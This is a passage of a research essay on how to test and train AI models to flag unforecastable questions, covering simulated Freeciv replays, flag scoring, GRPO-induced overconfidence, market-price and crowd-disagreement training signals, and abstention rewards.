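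One miss also cannot show that the question was unforecastable. In early summer, evidence for a higher probability may have been available to anyone who looked in the right place, may have existed only inside AI companies, or may not have existed at all. A 5% forecast followed by a solution in September is consistent with all three.

A pattern of misses is more informative than a single miss. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts and finds that most were too low. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. Todd had also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

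These misses are correlated. Todd explains that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Forecasters who expected a slowdown would have guessed too low on almost every measure. Todd also mentions forecasts that held up, such as the expectation of little effect on employment so far, and a forecast of AI companies' revenue that may prove too high.

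Errors that are consistently in the same direction suggest poor calibration more than an absence of evidence, because forecasters can correct for them. Some people did better than the superforecasters. Todd calculates that forecasters would have done fairly well by assuming that whatever AI company leaders expected within six months would take six to eighteen months. That rule is easier to find in hindsight, but it suggests AI progress was at least partly forecastable.

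A model asked about the Millennium problems in early summer 2026 would have had no good base rate, since AI had never solved one and its abilities were changing quickly. It could reasonably have given a low probability, but it should not have said that more research was unlikely to change that estimate, because a search could have shown that forecasts of AI progress had been too low for more than a year.

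## How could a claim of unforecastability be checked?

A forecaster's calibration can be checked once the outcomes are known, but an unforecastability flag is harder to check because each event happens only once and nobody observes its true probability. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) proves a general version of this problem. Without assumptions about how the data arise, there is a limit to how narrow a confidence interval for the probability behind a yes/no outcome can be.

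Collecting many outcomes helps to check the claim, but the result still depends on which tests are used. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) calls a set of forecasts indistinguishable from reality if no test in a chosen class can tell the real outcomes from ones drawn at random using the forecast probabilities. Base-rate forecasts might pass every test in that class and still fail a test outside it. In practice, the claim that nobody could forecast better than the base rate means that none of the methods tried did better.

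Researchers could label questions using simulated worlds, large classes of similar events, the best available forecasts, or the same question asked at several horizons. Only simulated worlds can confirm that a question is unforecastable. The other sources can show that a question was wrongly flagged as unforecastable, but they provide only limited evidence that a flag is correct.

### Replaying a game a thousand times

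The Forecasting Research Institute uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which rival civilizations found cities, form alliances and fight wars. As Alexander explains, a researcher can reload a saved game as often as they like and see the whole range of outcomes.

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) ran eight games to turn 60, with the computer playing all five civilizations. They then replayed each game 1,000 times from that point. If two civilizations are at war at turn 90 in 300 of the replays, the true probability of that war, q, is about 30%, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. They gave 24 language models a written report of each game at turn 60 and asked about later wars, alliances, conquests and changes of government.

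If q is known, the most anyone could gain over the base rate b is (b − q)², by the earlier formula for the expected Brier score. If a war happens in 50% of comparable games and 50% of the replays, the possible gain is zero, and flagging the question as unforecastable is correct. If it happens in 90% of the replays instead, the possible gain is 0.16.

On 750 questions with q between 5% and 95%, no model did as well as the base rate, which Lee and colleagues took from similar questions in the other seven games. The replays show that the questions were forecastable, though someone who saw only these scores might conclude that they weren't. The researchers report each forecaster's average squared distance from q. Always answering 50% has an expected Brier score of 0.25 and a distance of 0.075, so the best possible expected score, the average of q(1 − q), is 0.175. Adding 0.175 to each forecaster's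 distance gives its expected Brier score. Skill is 1 − (Brier score / base-rate Brier score).

| Forecaster | Squared distance from q | Expected Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows q | 0 | 0.175 | 0.30 |
| Base rate | 0.074 | 0.249 | 0 |
| Always 50% | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.00 |
| Best language model | 0.103 | 0.278 | −0.12 |

The models used their lowest reasoning settings, which may have hurt their scores. But when the researchers gave seven of them more reasoning on 200 questions, all seven still scored worse than they would have by always answering 50%.

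The replays start from the full saved game, which includes a map and research plans that the report leaves out. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some of the models' error may therefore be unavoidable. For the same reason, a large gap between q and the base rate does not prove that a reader of the report could have made a better forecast. However, Catt shows that summarizing information can never increase forecastability, so if the full saved game does not improve on the base rate, the report cannot either.

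To show that a question is forecastable from the report, researchers need a method that succeeds using the report alone. Lee and colleagues found one for a simulated epidemic. Standard equations for the spread of infection, using only numbers in the report, beat 17 of the 24 models.

Replays can also measure how much news should change a forecast, which nobody can observe for a single real event. Lee and colleagues paired questions with facts about the next 30 turns, such as that a civilization had lost three cities, and counted outcomes only in the replays where the fact was true. The fact changed the probability by less than 3 percentage points in 174 of 400 pairs, and by at least 15 in 63 pairs. A model that can recognize useless research should distinguish these two groups of pairs.

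The main weakness of simulation is that governments are much more complicated than Freeciv's computer players. A model might learn which events the game's rules make random and still learn nothing about cabinet reshuffles. There is some evidence that errors carry over from the game to real data. In Freeciv, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded the models' 75th-percentile estimates 56% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if the estimates were well calibrated, and the models made the same kind of error on historical measles data. But these are errors in the size of estimates, so they do not show that skill at flagging unforecastable questions would carry over too.

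### Events that every method fails to forecast

Researchers could instead take a large class of real events, such as ministers' resignations by month, and try to forecast it with every good method. If none beats the base rate, they would label the class unforecastable. That label could be wrong, because in the Freeciv results 24 models all failed on questions that could be partly forecast from the saved games.

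Small samples can also hide real skill. In the earlier example, knowing whether a minister is under investigation improves the expected monthly Brier score by only 0.0036. If the months are independent, researchers would need about 700 of them before the expected gain was twice its standard error. With 200 months, they could easily conclude that nothing beats the base rate.

The choice of base rate matters too. Lee and colleagues also grouped Freeciv questions more broadly, so that questions about completing "at least one" wonder and "at least three" shared a base rate. This raised the base rate's squared distance from q from 0.074 to 0.108, and one model then beat the base rate. A researcher who used only the broader groups would have credited that model with skill it may not have had.

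### Borrowing the best available forecast

A market price, a superforecaster's estimate or a leading AI system's forecast can be used to label a single question before the event happens. Suppose the base rate for a resignation is 3% and a well-calibrated market puts the probability at 40%. The traders evidently know something, so it would be wrong to flag the question as unforecastable. A market price of 3% would support the flag, but less strongly than the 40% price counts against it, because perhaps nobody has looked into the question.

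Where a busy market exists, its price is a sensible choice, since Dominus found no forecaster that reliably beat it. AI forecasters can cover questions that have no market, but their labels may be least reliable on politics. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, expert human forecasters found that AI agents' main strategic errors were in judging leaders' incentives and whether leaders would carry out their stated plans. Resignations and wartime alignments depend heavily on both, so labels from such agents would probably make these questions look less forecastable than they are.

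### Asking the same question at several horizons

Researchers could ask forecasters a week, a month and a year before 1 June whether two countries will be at war on that date. If the forecasters beat the base rate a month ahead but not a year ahead, they evidently understand the subject, so their failure at a year is better evidence of a limit on how far ahead the question can be forecast than failure at every horizon would be. However, all three forecasts concern the same outcome, so they are not independent tests.

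The method also needs a good forecaster. In an earlier paper, also called *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) had nine models forecast Freeciv games at seven horizons. The models' average Brier score worsened from 0.205 at 30 turns to 0.287 at 150 turns, then improved to 0.264 at 210. The models could read the game reports almost perfectly, so misreading does not explain the errors. But each question was scored against only one continuation of the game, so the scores could not separate poor forecasting from chance.

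The later replays provided a way to check a claim of unforecastability. Between 30 and 150 turns ahead, the possible gain over the base rate fell by 40%, from 0.096 to 0.057, which means much of the useful information had disappeared. The models' average squared distance from q barely changed, staying between 0.136 and 0.149, because the models had used so little of that information at any horizon.

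### A matched test

Labels are useful only if a model can't guess them from the wording of the questions. One solution is to ask every question in the same words and vary only the reason for the uncertainty. For example, each question could be "Today is 5 December 2026. Give your best estimate of the date on which this person's time in this post ended or will end." The prompt would also give the date the person took office, since a model trained before July 2026 may not know that John Healey is Chancellor.

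| Cause of uncertainty | Person | Good answer without search | Good answer with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past fact the model may not know | Francis Reichelderfer | A rough estimate, and a suggestion to look it up | The recorded date |
| Recent event after training | Rachel Reeves | A warning that the post may have changed hands | 20 July 2026 |
| Forecastable future event | António Guterres | 31 December 2026, with slight doubt | Almost the same |
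| Unforecastable future event | John Healey | A wide range of dates and a flag | Almost the same |

Search should change the answers about Reichelderfer and Reeves, but hardly affect those about Guterres and Healey. It might add a little doubt about Guterres because the selection of his successor has stalled. If it greatly changes the forecast for Healey, either the model has found useful information or irrelevant material has swayed it. One case can't show which, but over many such cases, scores would improve only if the information was useful.

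The search tool must not reveal later events. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes a benchmark that prevents this by giving forecasting agents a frozen copy of the internet. The benchmark has 1,907 questions whose outcomes are already known.

A model may still infer the answer from the name, because it may recognize Reichelderfer as a historical figure. A stricter version would keep the name and change only the date. A model trained until early 2026 could receive the Reeves question twice, dated 1 June and then 5 December, each time with a copy of the web from that day. A range of dates would be a reasonable answer in June, but in December the model should find the actual date and drop any flag it raised before.

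### Scoring the flags

A model makes a false flag when it flags a question where available information would have improved on the base rate. It misses a flag when it fails to flag a question where available information would not have improved on the base rate. Aggarwal combines both errors using Youden's J, which is the share of unforecastable questions that the model flags minus the share of other questions that it flags. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

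How far a user can trust a flag also depends on how common unforecastable questions are, which J does not measure. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are unforecastable, and a model flags 90% of them and 5% of the rest. Its J is high, at 0.85, but a third of its flags (45 of 135) are false. In the earlier example of an evening's research, flags were worth trusting only if fewer than one in ten was false.

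When the true labels are unknown, researchers can compare the best forecaster's skill on flagged and unflagged questions. These figures are invented:

| Questions | Base-rate Brier score | Best forecaster's Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Flagged | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

The flag is informative, because flagging half the questions at random would have given an expected skill of about 0.28 in both groups. The equal base-rate scores also show that the model did not simply flag rarer or more common events. But some flags could still be wrong, since a skill of 0.05 would also result if the forecaster had a skill of 0.5 on a tenth of the flagged questions and none on the others.

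The forecaster must be independent of the model that produces the flags. Otherwise, a model with no information about ministers could flag every question about them, and its own bad forecasts would appear to confirm the flags. Researchers should also choose the best forecaster using a separate set of questions, because the top scorer among hundreds may just be lucky. The sample must also be large. If the forecasts are calibrated and the questions independent, researchers would need about 300 flagged questions for a gain of 0.01 to be twice its standard error.

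### How close do existing benchmarks come?

No published benchmark seems to include all four kinds of question, test models on them with and without search, and check the flags against forecasting skill, although one may exist under another name. Aggarwal's test of share prices and other unpredictable events comes closest. It uses the same panel of data for answerable and unanswerable questions and lets the model request a web search, but it supplies no search results.

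None of Aggarwal's 12 models declined any of the 864 answerable questions, while their J scores ranged from 0 to 0.88. We can infer little from this about false flags on real forecasting questions, because the models could read the answers off the panel. The questions in the set that Aggarwal made to remove the cue "will" also require no political judgement. They include answerable questions about the future, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour, and unanswerable ones about the past, such as what a covered die shows.

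Other benchmarks supply different parts of the test. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) introduces questions about obscure facts and about events that happened after a model's training, but none about the future. *ForecastBench-Sim* provides true probabilities, but the models only give forecasts and don't flag questions as unforecastable.

### Why labels expire

A label based on forecasters' failures may become wrong as forecasters improve. *AI Forecasting in 2026* estimates that leading general-purpose models gain about 0.9 points per question each month on a tournament scale. Good supporting software, such as research tools, adds about as much as nine months of that progress. A label based on the failure of a model without such software could already be out of date when researchers create it. If a new forecaster scored 0.15 on the flagged questions in the invented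 example, its skill there would be 0.25, and many of the flags would be false.

If a newer forecaster correctly answers a question flagged as unforecastable, using only information that was public on the day of the flag, then the flag was wrong, even if earlier methods could not have answered the question. But if the forecaster needs information published later, the flag may have been right at the time. Researchers could test this by running the newer forecaster on a copy of the web saved that day. However, a newer model may have learned the outcome in training, in which case its success would not show that the question was forecastable.

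Researchers would have to keep testing new forecasters on new questions of the same kind. Each "unforecastable" label should record its date, the forecast horizon, the information forecasters could use, the base rate and the best forecaster's skill, so that others can tell when the label needs replacing.

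## Which training signals could teach a model to flag unforecastable questions?

Developers could train a model on labels showing which questions are forecastable, but reliable labels are scarce and go out of date. Researchers have mostly used event outcomes, market prices, the spread of people's forecasts, and rewards for abstaining, which are easier to collect. Nobody designed these signals to teach a model to flag unforecastable questions, though some are better suited to it than others.

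### Learning from outcomes

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. For forecasting, the obvious reward is a proper scoring rule, which scores the forecast against the outcome and gives the best average score for reporting the true probability.

A single outcome can still reward the wrong forecast. Suppose one forecaster gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads and another gives it 60%. The first gets a Brier score of 0.25 either way, while the second gets 0.16 if the coin lands heads and 0.36 if it lands tails, where lower is better. On average the first forecaster's score is better by only 0.01, and it takes about 400 tosses for that difference to reach twice its standard error. A model trained on a few dozen such questions could easily learn to answer 60%.

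Amit Levy measured the effect of this noise for an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*. Levy took school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 and trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, in three ways:

- *True answers.* The reward depended on how far the model's answer was from the right one.
- *Coin flips.* Levy treated each right answer as a percentage and replaced it with 100 or 0 at random. A problem whose answer was 30 had a 30% chance of becoming 100. Answering 30 still earned the best reward on average, as in forecasting.
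- *Format only.* The model earned a reward just for laying out its answer correctly.

After 512 problems, the model trained on true answers got about 75% right, the format-only model 67.5%, and the models trained on coin flips 65% on average. Levy concludes that noisy feedback was usually worse than no feedback about the answers. The evidence for this is thin, because the 2.5-point gap is no larger than the standard deviation between coin-flip runs. The advantage of true answers over coin flips, about 10 points, is much more convincing.

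Levy also trained models on real questions that had already resolved, letting them read old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models ended up answering 50% to every question. They had not learned which questions are unforecastable, even though an answer of 50% can look like an expression of uncertainty. They would give a 50% chance even to a resignation with a base rate of 3%.

### How a training algorithm can cause overconfidence

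In a note added to the thesis in October 2026, Levy regrets a detail of the training algorithm and says it weakens the outcome-based results. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times. For each answer, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the advantage, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

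*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found that the division makes forecasts overconfident. As an invented example, suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and the model forecasts 60%, 70% and 80% in three attempts. The reward is the negative Brier score.

| Forecast | Reward if the event happens | Reward if it does not | Average advantage without the division | Average advantage with it |
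|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.16 | −0.36 | −0.003 | −0.54 |
| 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | +0.007 | +0.11 |
| 80% | −0.04 | −0.64 | −0.003 | +0.43 |

Training correctly favours the 70% forecast without division by the standard deviation, but favours 80% with it. The three rewards have a standard deviation of 0.05 when the event happens and 0.11 when it does not. Dividing by the larger number shrinks the penalty that the 80% forecast should receive when the event does not happen. This imbalance grows as forecasts drift upwards, which pushes them higher still.

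Bereket and Leskovec tested GRPO with the log score as the reward, both with and without its division by the standard deviation of rewards. In a simulation with 20 categories of question, each with its own hidden rate, standard GRPO drove the forecasts to 1% for every category with a rate below 50% and to 99% for every category with a rate above 50%. The average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies was 0.24, compared with less than 0.01 when they removed the division. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The gap was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it.

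Accuracy was almost the same either way, because forecasts of 55% and 99% fall on the same side of 50%. A developer who checked only accuracy would miss the problem. But it would severely weaken a flag, because the model would forecast 99% for both near coin flips and near certainties.

The division may not explain everything that went wrong in Levy's experiments, because it pushes forecasts towards the extremes, while Levy's models ended up at 50% on real questions. Levy's explanation, that outcomes were too noisy for training on that scale, could still be right.

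### Outcomes on a larger scale

Other teams have had much better results using outcomes as the training signal. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions and news headlines. It forecast about as accurately as OpenAI's o1 and was much better calibrated. They estimate that its bets would have returned over 10% in simulated trading on Polymarket, although none of the models in the paper had a better Brier score than the market.

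*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) improved the Brier score of Qwen3-32B by 27% and halved its calibration error. It used 5,120 yes/no questions for training, according to *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, while the earlier 14-billion-parameter model used more than 110,000 resolved events, according to *FutureWorld* (2026).

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model mainly on about 50,000 questions that other models wrote from news articles. They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, as the 2025 Turtel project had. On 302 later questions, the model had a better Brier score than GPT OSS 120B, an open model 15 times its size. Training also improved its calibration on ordinary factual and science questions.

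These projects show that models can learn calibration from outcomes, but not which change was responsible. Each project trained on more than 5,000 questions, compared with 512 problems in Levy's arithmetic experiment, and at least two of the projects also changed the algorithm.

Chandak and colleagues' choice of reward is especially relevant to flagging unforecastable questions. Their questions are open-ended, such as who will be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date, and the model gives an answer and a probability q that it is right. One reward they tested, based only on the Brier score, is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the answer's true chance of being right is c, the model maximizes its average reward by setting q to c, which gives c².

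An answer with a 5% chance of being right earns an average reward of 0.0025, barely more than the zero for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. The model trained with this reward answered "Unknown" in about 40% of samples. Chandak and colleagues wanted it to keep guessing, so they added a bonus of 1 for every right answer. The same guess then earned 0.0525 on average, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of samples.

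The model trained without the bonus had in effect learned to flag questions it was unlikely to answer correctly, whatever the reason. It read articles published at least a month before each question resolved. If it answered "Unknown" about the Ukrainian prime minister, someone who had read the news from the week the question resolved might still have known the likely winner. Adding the bonus made sense for forecasting, but it shows how easily a reward for accuracy can remove any habit of abstaining a model has.

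Outcome training can also reward a model for being certain about events nobody could have foreseen, if the questions reveal their answers. Over 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues initially selected contained the answer, and training without removing these leaks made the model worse at forecasting.

Even with clean questions and plenty of data, a proper scoring rule trains a model only on what probability to give. If an answer of 50% earns the best possible reward, the reward doesn't train the model to recognize whether a search would have changed that number. Bereket and Leskovec add that calibrated forecasts don't necessarily mean the model reasoned carefully about uncertainty in the text it wrote before answering.

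### Market prices as stand-ins for the truth

A market price is a much less noisy training signal than an outcome. If a contract trades at 50 cents, a forecast of 50% always scores higher than one of 60%, so the model doesn't need hundreds of examples to learn the difference.

Levy used the 512 most traded yes/no questions on Polymarket. An AI search tool summarized the news on each question, and the reward compared the model's forecast with the current price. The table gives the average log score against market prices, where lower is better. Assuming natural logarithms, always answering 50% would score 0.69.

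| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.66 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (no extra training) | 0.62 | – |

After training, all three small models outperformed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the comparison makes them look stronger than they are. They were trained to predict prices, which is what the test measures, and Claude did only slightly better than always forecasting 50%. Levy later found that eight of the 1,024 summaries prepared for the experiments contained the market price or something close to it, too few to explain the gap.

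The three models finished at about the same level despite their different sizes, and Levy infers that the summaries limited their performance. When the summaries were longer, Claude improved more than the small models. The trained models also treated the summaries as accurate. In one case, a summary wrongly implied that a market on the Israel-Iran ceasefire had already resolved to "yes", and the model answered 100% while the market price was under 1%.

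A model can learn good forecasts from market prices even though traders often know things it does not. Suppose traders have heard about a leaked resignation letter in one month out of 100 and price a minister's departure at 90%, while in the other 99 months they price it at 2%. If the model cannot tell the months apart, training with a proper scoring rule teaches it to forecast the average price, 2.9%, which is the right forecast for someone who has not heard about the leak.

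The traders' systematic errors are a bigger problem, because averaging does not remove them. Market prices on political questions are often too close to 50%, so a model trained on them would probably learn to be too uncertain about politics. It could then appear to recognize unforecastable questions when it had only copied the traders' bias toward 50%.

Training on prices also limits what a model can discover. Bereket and Leskovec warn that using probability estimates as targets requires good estimates in advance and leaves a model less room to improve on them. If traders have overlooked some evidence and left a price at the base rate, a model that finds the evidence loses reward for using it, whereas training on outcomes would eventually reward it.

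### Learning from disagreement

A market price combines everyone's opinion into one number. Individual forecasts also show how much people disagree, such as whether 50 people all say 60% or give answers ranging from 20% to 95%. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* introduces the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, a method for learning from that difference.

The calibrator is a small add-on to another model. It reads a question and the other model's first forecast, and it replaces that single probability with a curve showing how plausible each probability from 0 to 100% is. The curve is a beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. They behave roughly like counts of past cases in which an event did and did not happen. The mean of the curve, α/(α + β), is the corrected forecast. If we call the mean m, the variance is

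m(1 − m)/(α + β + 1).

The researchers call this variance epistemic uncertainty because it measures doubt about the probability itself. Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 60%, but their variances are 0.005 and 0.04. Most of the plausible probabilities lie between about 53% and 67% for the first distribution and between about 40% and 80% for the second.

Outcomes can't teach the model whether Beta(30, 20) or Beta(3, 2) is the right curve. The probability that a curve gives to a single yes/no outcome depends only on its mean, and both curves have a mean of 0.6, so they earn the same log score whatever happens. The researchers therefore train the calibrator with two penalties at once, one based on the log score of its mean against the outcome and the other on the difference between its curve and a histogram of human forecasts.

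In a simulation with 30,000 questions, a model trained only on outcomes learned Beta(0.6, 0.8) for questions whose true curve was Beta(5, 5). The learned curve had about the right mean but a very different shape. When the model was also trained on simulated human forecasts, it learned Beta(4.5, 5.0), which is close to the true curve. This was an ideal case, because the simulated people drew their forecasts from the true curve.

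For the real version, the researchers collected 11,355 resolved questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, just over half of them about politics. They trained on questions that resolved before April 2025 and tested on 1,614 that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. The calibrator uses a one-billion-parameter language model, and in practice it mixes five beta distributions so that it can represent a divided crowd.

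The test questions resolved to "no" 83% of the time. Someone who knew this and always forecast 17% would have a Brier score of about 0.141. The last column compares each forecaster with that benchmark.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the human crowd | 0.061 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 0.146 | −0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with calibrator (outcomes only) | 0.128 | 0.09 |
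| Claude Sonnet 4 with calibrator (outcomes and crowd) | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-32B alone | 0.158 | −0.12 |
| Qwen3-32B trained by Turtel and colleagues | 0.137 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-32B with calibrator (outcomes and crowd) | 0.133 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B alone | 0.185 | −0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B trained by Chandak and colleagues | 0.157 | −0.11 |
| Qwen3-8B with calibrator (outcomes and crowd) | 0.137 | 0.03 |

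The calibrator improved every model and beat both of the specially trained forecasters. But most of the improvement only brought the models up to the base rate, and the crowd data added very little beyond training on outcomes. The human crowd did far better, probably in part because people could follow the news, which the calibrator doesn't use. The crowd's skill also shows that many of these questions were forecastable, so a flag based on the models' own failures would often have been wrong.

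The calibrator transferred reasonably well to 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a market it was not trained on. It improved the Brier score of Qwen3-32B from 0.238 to 0.228 and that of Qwen3-8B from 0.258 to 0.235. Two standard methods for correcting overconfidence made calibration worse on the same questions.

### Can agreement serve as a flag?

Low variance among forecasts with a middling mean looks like a promising sign that a question is unforecastable. It comes closer than the other training signals to separating chance from ignorance. If well-informed people all put an event at about 60%, they agree about the odds but still cannot say whether it will happen. If their forecasts are scattered, some of them may know something the others could find out.

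The researchers report that questions with higher calibrator variance tended to have worse Brier scores, whereas the models' stated confidence predicted the scores inconsistently. Part of this relationship follows from the formula for the variance, which contains the factor m(1 − m), where m is the mean. That factor is also the expected Brier score of a calibrated forecast, so the variance and the Brier score both tend to be low when the mean is near 0 or 100%. Testing whether the variance adds information beyond the mean would require comparing questions with the same mean and different variances.

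A flag would need more than that, because the spread of forecasts can mislead in both directions. These are plausible patterns for four of the earlier examples:

| Question | Likely forecasts | Variance | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a fair coin land heads? | Almost all 50% | Low | Yes |
| Will António Guterres leave office this month? | Almost all about 95% | Low | No |
| Did a bill pass yesterday? (Some forecasters have looked it up.) | Some 50%, some near 0 or 100% | High | No |
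| Which side would a country take in an unprecedented war? | Some near 5%, some near 60% | High | Yes |

Requiring a middling mean correctly excludes Guterres, but it would also exclude a minister with a steady 3% risk of resigning. Her departure this month is as unforecastable as the coin. To flag such cases, the calibrator would have to compare its mean with the base rate. The forecasters disagree on the war question because nobody has a defensible base rate, so high variance doesn't mean that research would settle it.

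People can also agree and be wrong because they read the same newspapers or copy one another. The calibrator would then learn a narrow curve, which a user would take as strong evidence that there was nothing more to find.

Another weakness of the Polymarket data is that they contain prices, not individual forecasts, so the researchers built each histogram from the prices at different times while the market was open. A wide histogram then means that news moved the price, not that people disagreed on any one day, and someone forecasting today can't use news that arrives next month. Because about 63% of the questions came from Polymarket, the calibrator's variance mixes uncertainty that research could resolve now with uncertainty that only time will resolve.

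### Rewards for abstaining

Developers can also reward a model directly for saying "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, guessing never scores worse than abstaining. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used a reward that penalizes mistakes. For a chosen threshold τ, a right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and abstaining earns 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is p − τ, so the model should answer only if p is above τ.

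They trained Qwen3-14B on quiz questions from TriviaQA with thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%. They tested it on new questions with thresholds of 65% and 85%, and on a second dataset, NQ-Open. In a separate approach, they left the model unchanged and trained a selector to judge whether each of its answers was right. The results below are averages over the two test thresholds.

| Method | TriviaQA questions answered | Errors among answers | Average reward, TriviaQA | Average reward, NQ-Open |
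|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79% | 43% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Four versions of reinforcement learning | 28–46% | 22–31% | −0.027 to +0.009 | −0.077 to −0.023 |
| Original model, filtered by calibrated confidence | 20% | 23% | +0.024 | −0.031 |
| Separate selector | 31% | 14.5% | +0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

Reinforcement learning made the model much more cautious, but hardly better than one that never answers. Its results varied between training runs, and Terven and colleagues could not show that any version reliably beat another. The selector was clearly better on TriviaQA. On NQ-Open, every method did worse than always abstaining, so the skill did not transfer well even between two sets of factual questions.

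The model may learn so little from this reward partly because training subtracts the average reward of each group of answers. Suppose the model answers a question eight times without abstaining. At a threshold of 65%, right answers earn 0.35 and wrong ones lose 0.65. At 85%, they earn 0.15 and lose 0.85. Every reward is lower by 0.20, and so is the average, so the training signal is the same at both thresholds. The model learns how heavily mistakes are penalized only from groups in which it sometimes abstains. In the version trained on each question at all three thresholds, raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of TriviaQA questions answered by only two percentage points.

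*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found a similar insensitivity in 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should not lower abstention.

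Moon then trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%. It answered 31% of questions at 50%, but only 17% at a more lenient threshold of 30% that it hadn't seen in training. A version trained on four thresholds did answer less as the threshold rose. Both versions depended heavily on the prompt's wording. At a threshold of 75%, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions the first version answered from 1% to over 90%. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, did better at an unseen threshold, so these failures may not be general.

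Training a model to abstain can transfer more widely when the model already notices the flaw in a question. Li and Gu trained Qwen3-4B on a single problem about the cost of a phone call, with one of the rates missing. In ten training steps, the model learned to imitate what it would have written if told to abstain from unanswerable questions. Correct abstention rose from 47% to 86% across seven test sets, with gains on history and graduate-level science, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 91% to 87%. Training on the same problem with the missing rate restored had no such effect.

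Probes of the model's activations distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions equally well before and after training. Training reduced how often the model wrote that something was missing and then answered anyway, from 43% to under 5%. So it made the model act on a distinction it could already draw. Li and Gu also report that further training made the model wrongly abstain more often on hard science questions, where a gap in the model's knowledge can resemble a gap in the question. A flag is supposed to prevent this confusion. Fine-tuning on the Known-Unknown Questions carries a similar risk, since it may teach a style of reply more than a judgement about events.

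### Teaching the reason

Rewarding a model for saying "I don't know" does not teach it why the answer is unknown. If a model should answer only when it is at least 75% sure, it should abstain on both a coin toss and yesterday's vote on a bill when it is 50% sure of each. It gets the same reward for both, even though the coin toss is random and the vote could be looked up. If "Nobody can know this" earned the same reward as "I don't know", the model could say it about the vote too without being penalized.

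To teach the difference, the reward has to depend on something that differs between the two questions. One possibility is to let the model search during training and subtract a penalty for each search. Suppose the reward is the negative Brier score and the penalty is 0.05. Looking up the vote improves the expected score by 0.25, for a net gain of 0.20. Searching for news about the coin improves nothing, so the reward falls by 0.05. For a minister with no known troubles, an extra search might improve the expected score by 0.003, which is less than the penalty. Training this way would reward the model for recognizing when research stops being useful.

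Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, come fairly close to a training signal for flagging unforecastable questions. They trained a model on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions with a reward based on the Brier score. The model could search the web during training, but filters blocked anything published after each question's cutoff date. Calibration improved by 30% to 40%, and the average number of searches per attempt fell from 3.8 to 2.25, which Afifi and colleagues attribute to better discipline in handling evidence. If the model mainly dropped searches that would not have changed its forecast, it was learning part of what flagging requires. The average doesn't show whether this happened, because it would also fall if the model searched less on every question.

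A model may also stop researching a question that needs no flag. Once it knows that Guterres's term ends on 31 December, for example, it has no reason to keep searching. To flag a question, the model would also have to say that its forecast is hardly better than the base rate, and a developer could teach it to do this only with questions that have a base rate.

The reward also depends on how well the model uses what it finds. News articles have sometimes made models' forecasts worse. A model that reads badly gains little from searching, so it would learn to stop early and to flag questions it could have forecast if it read better.
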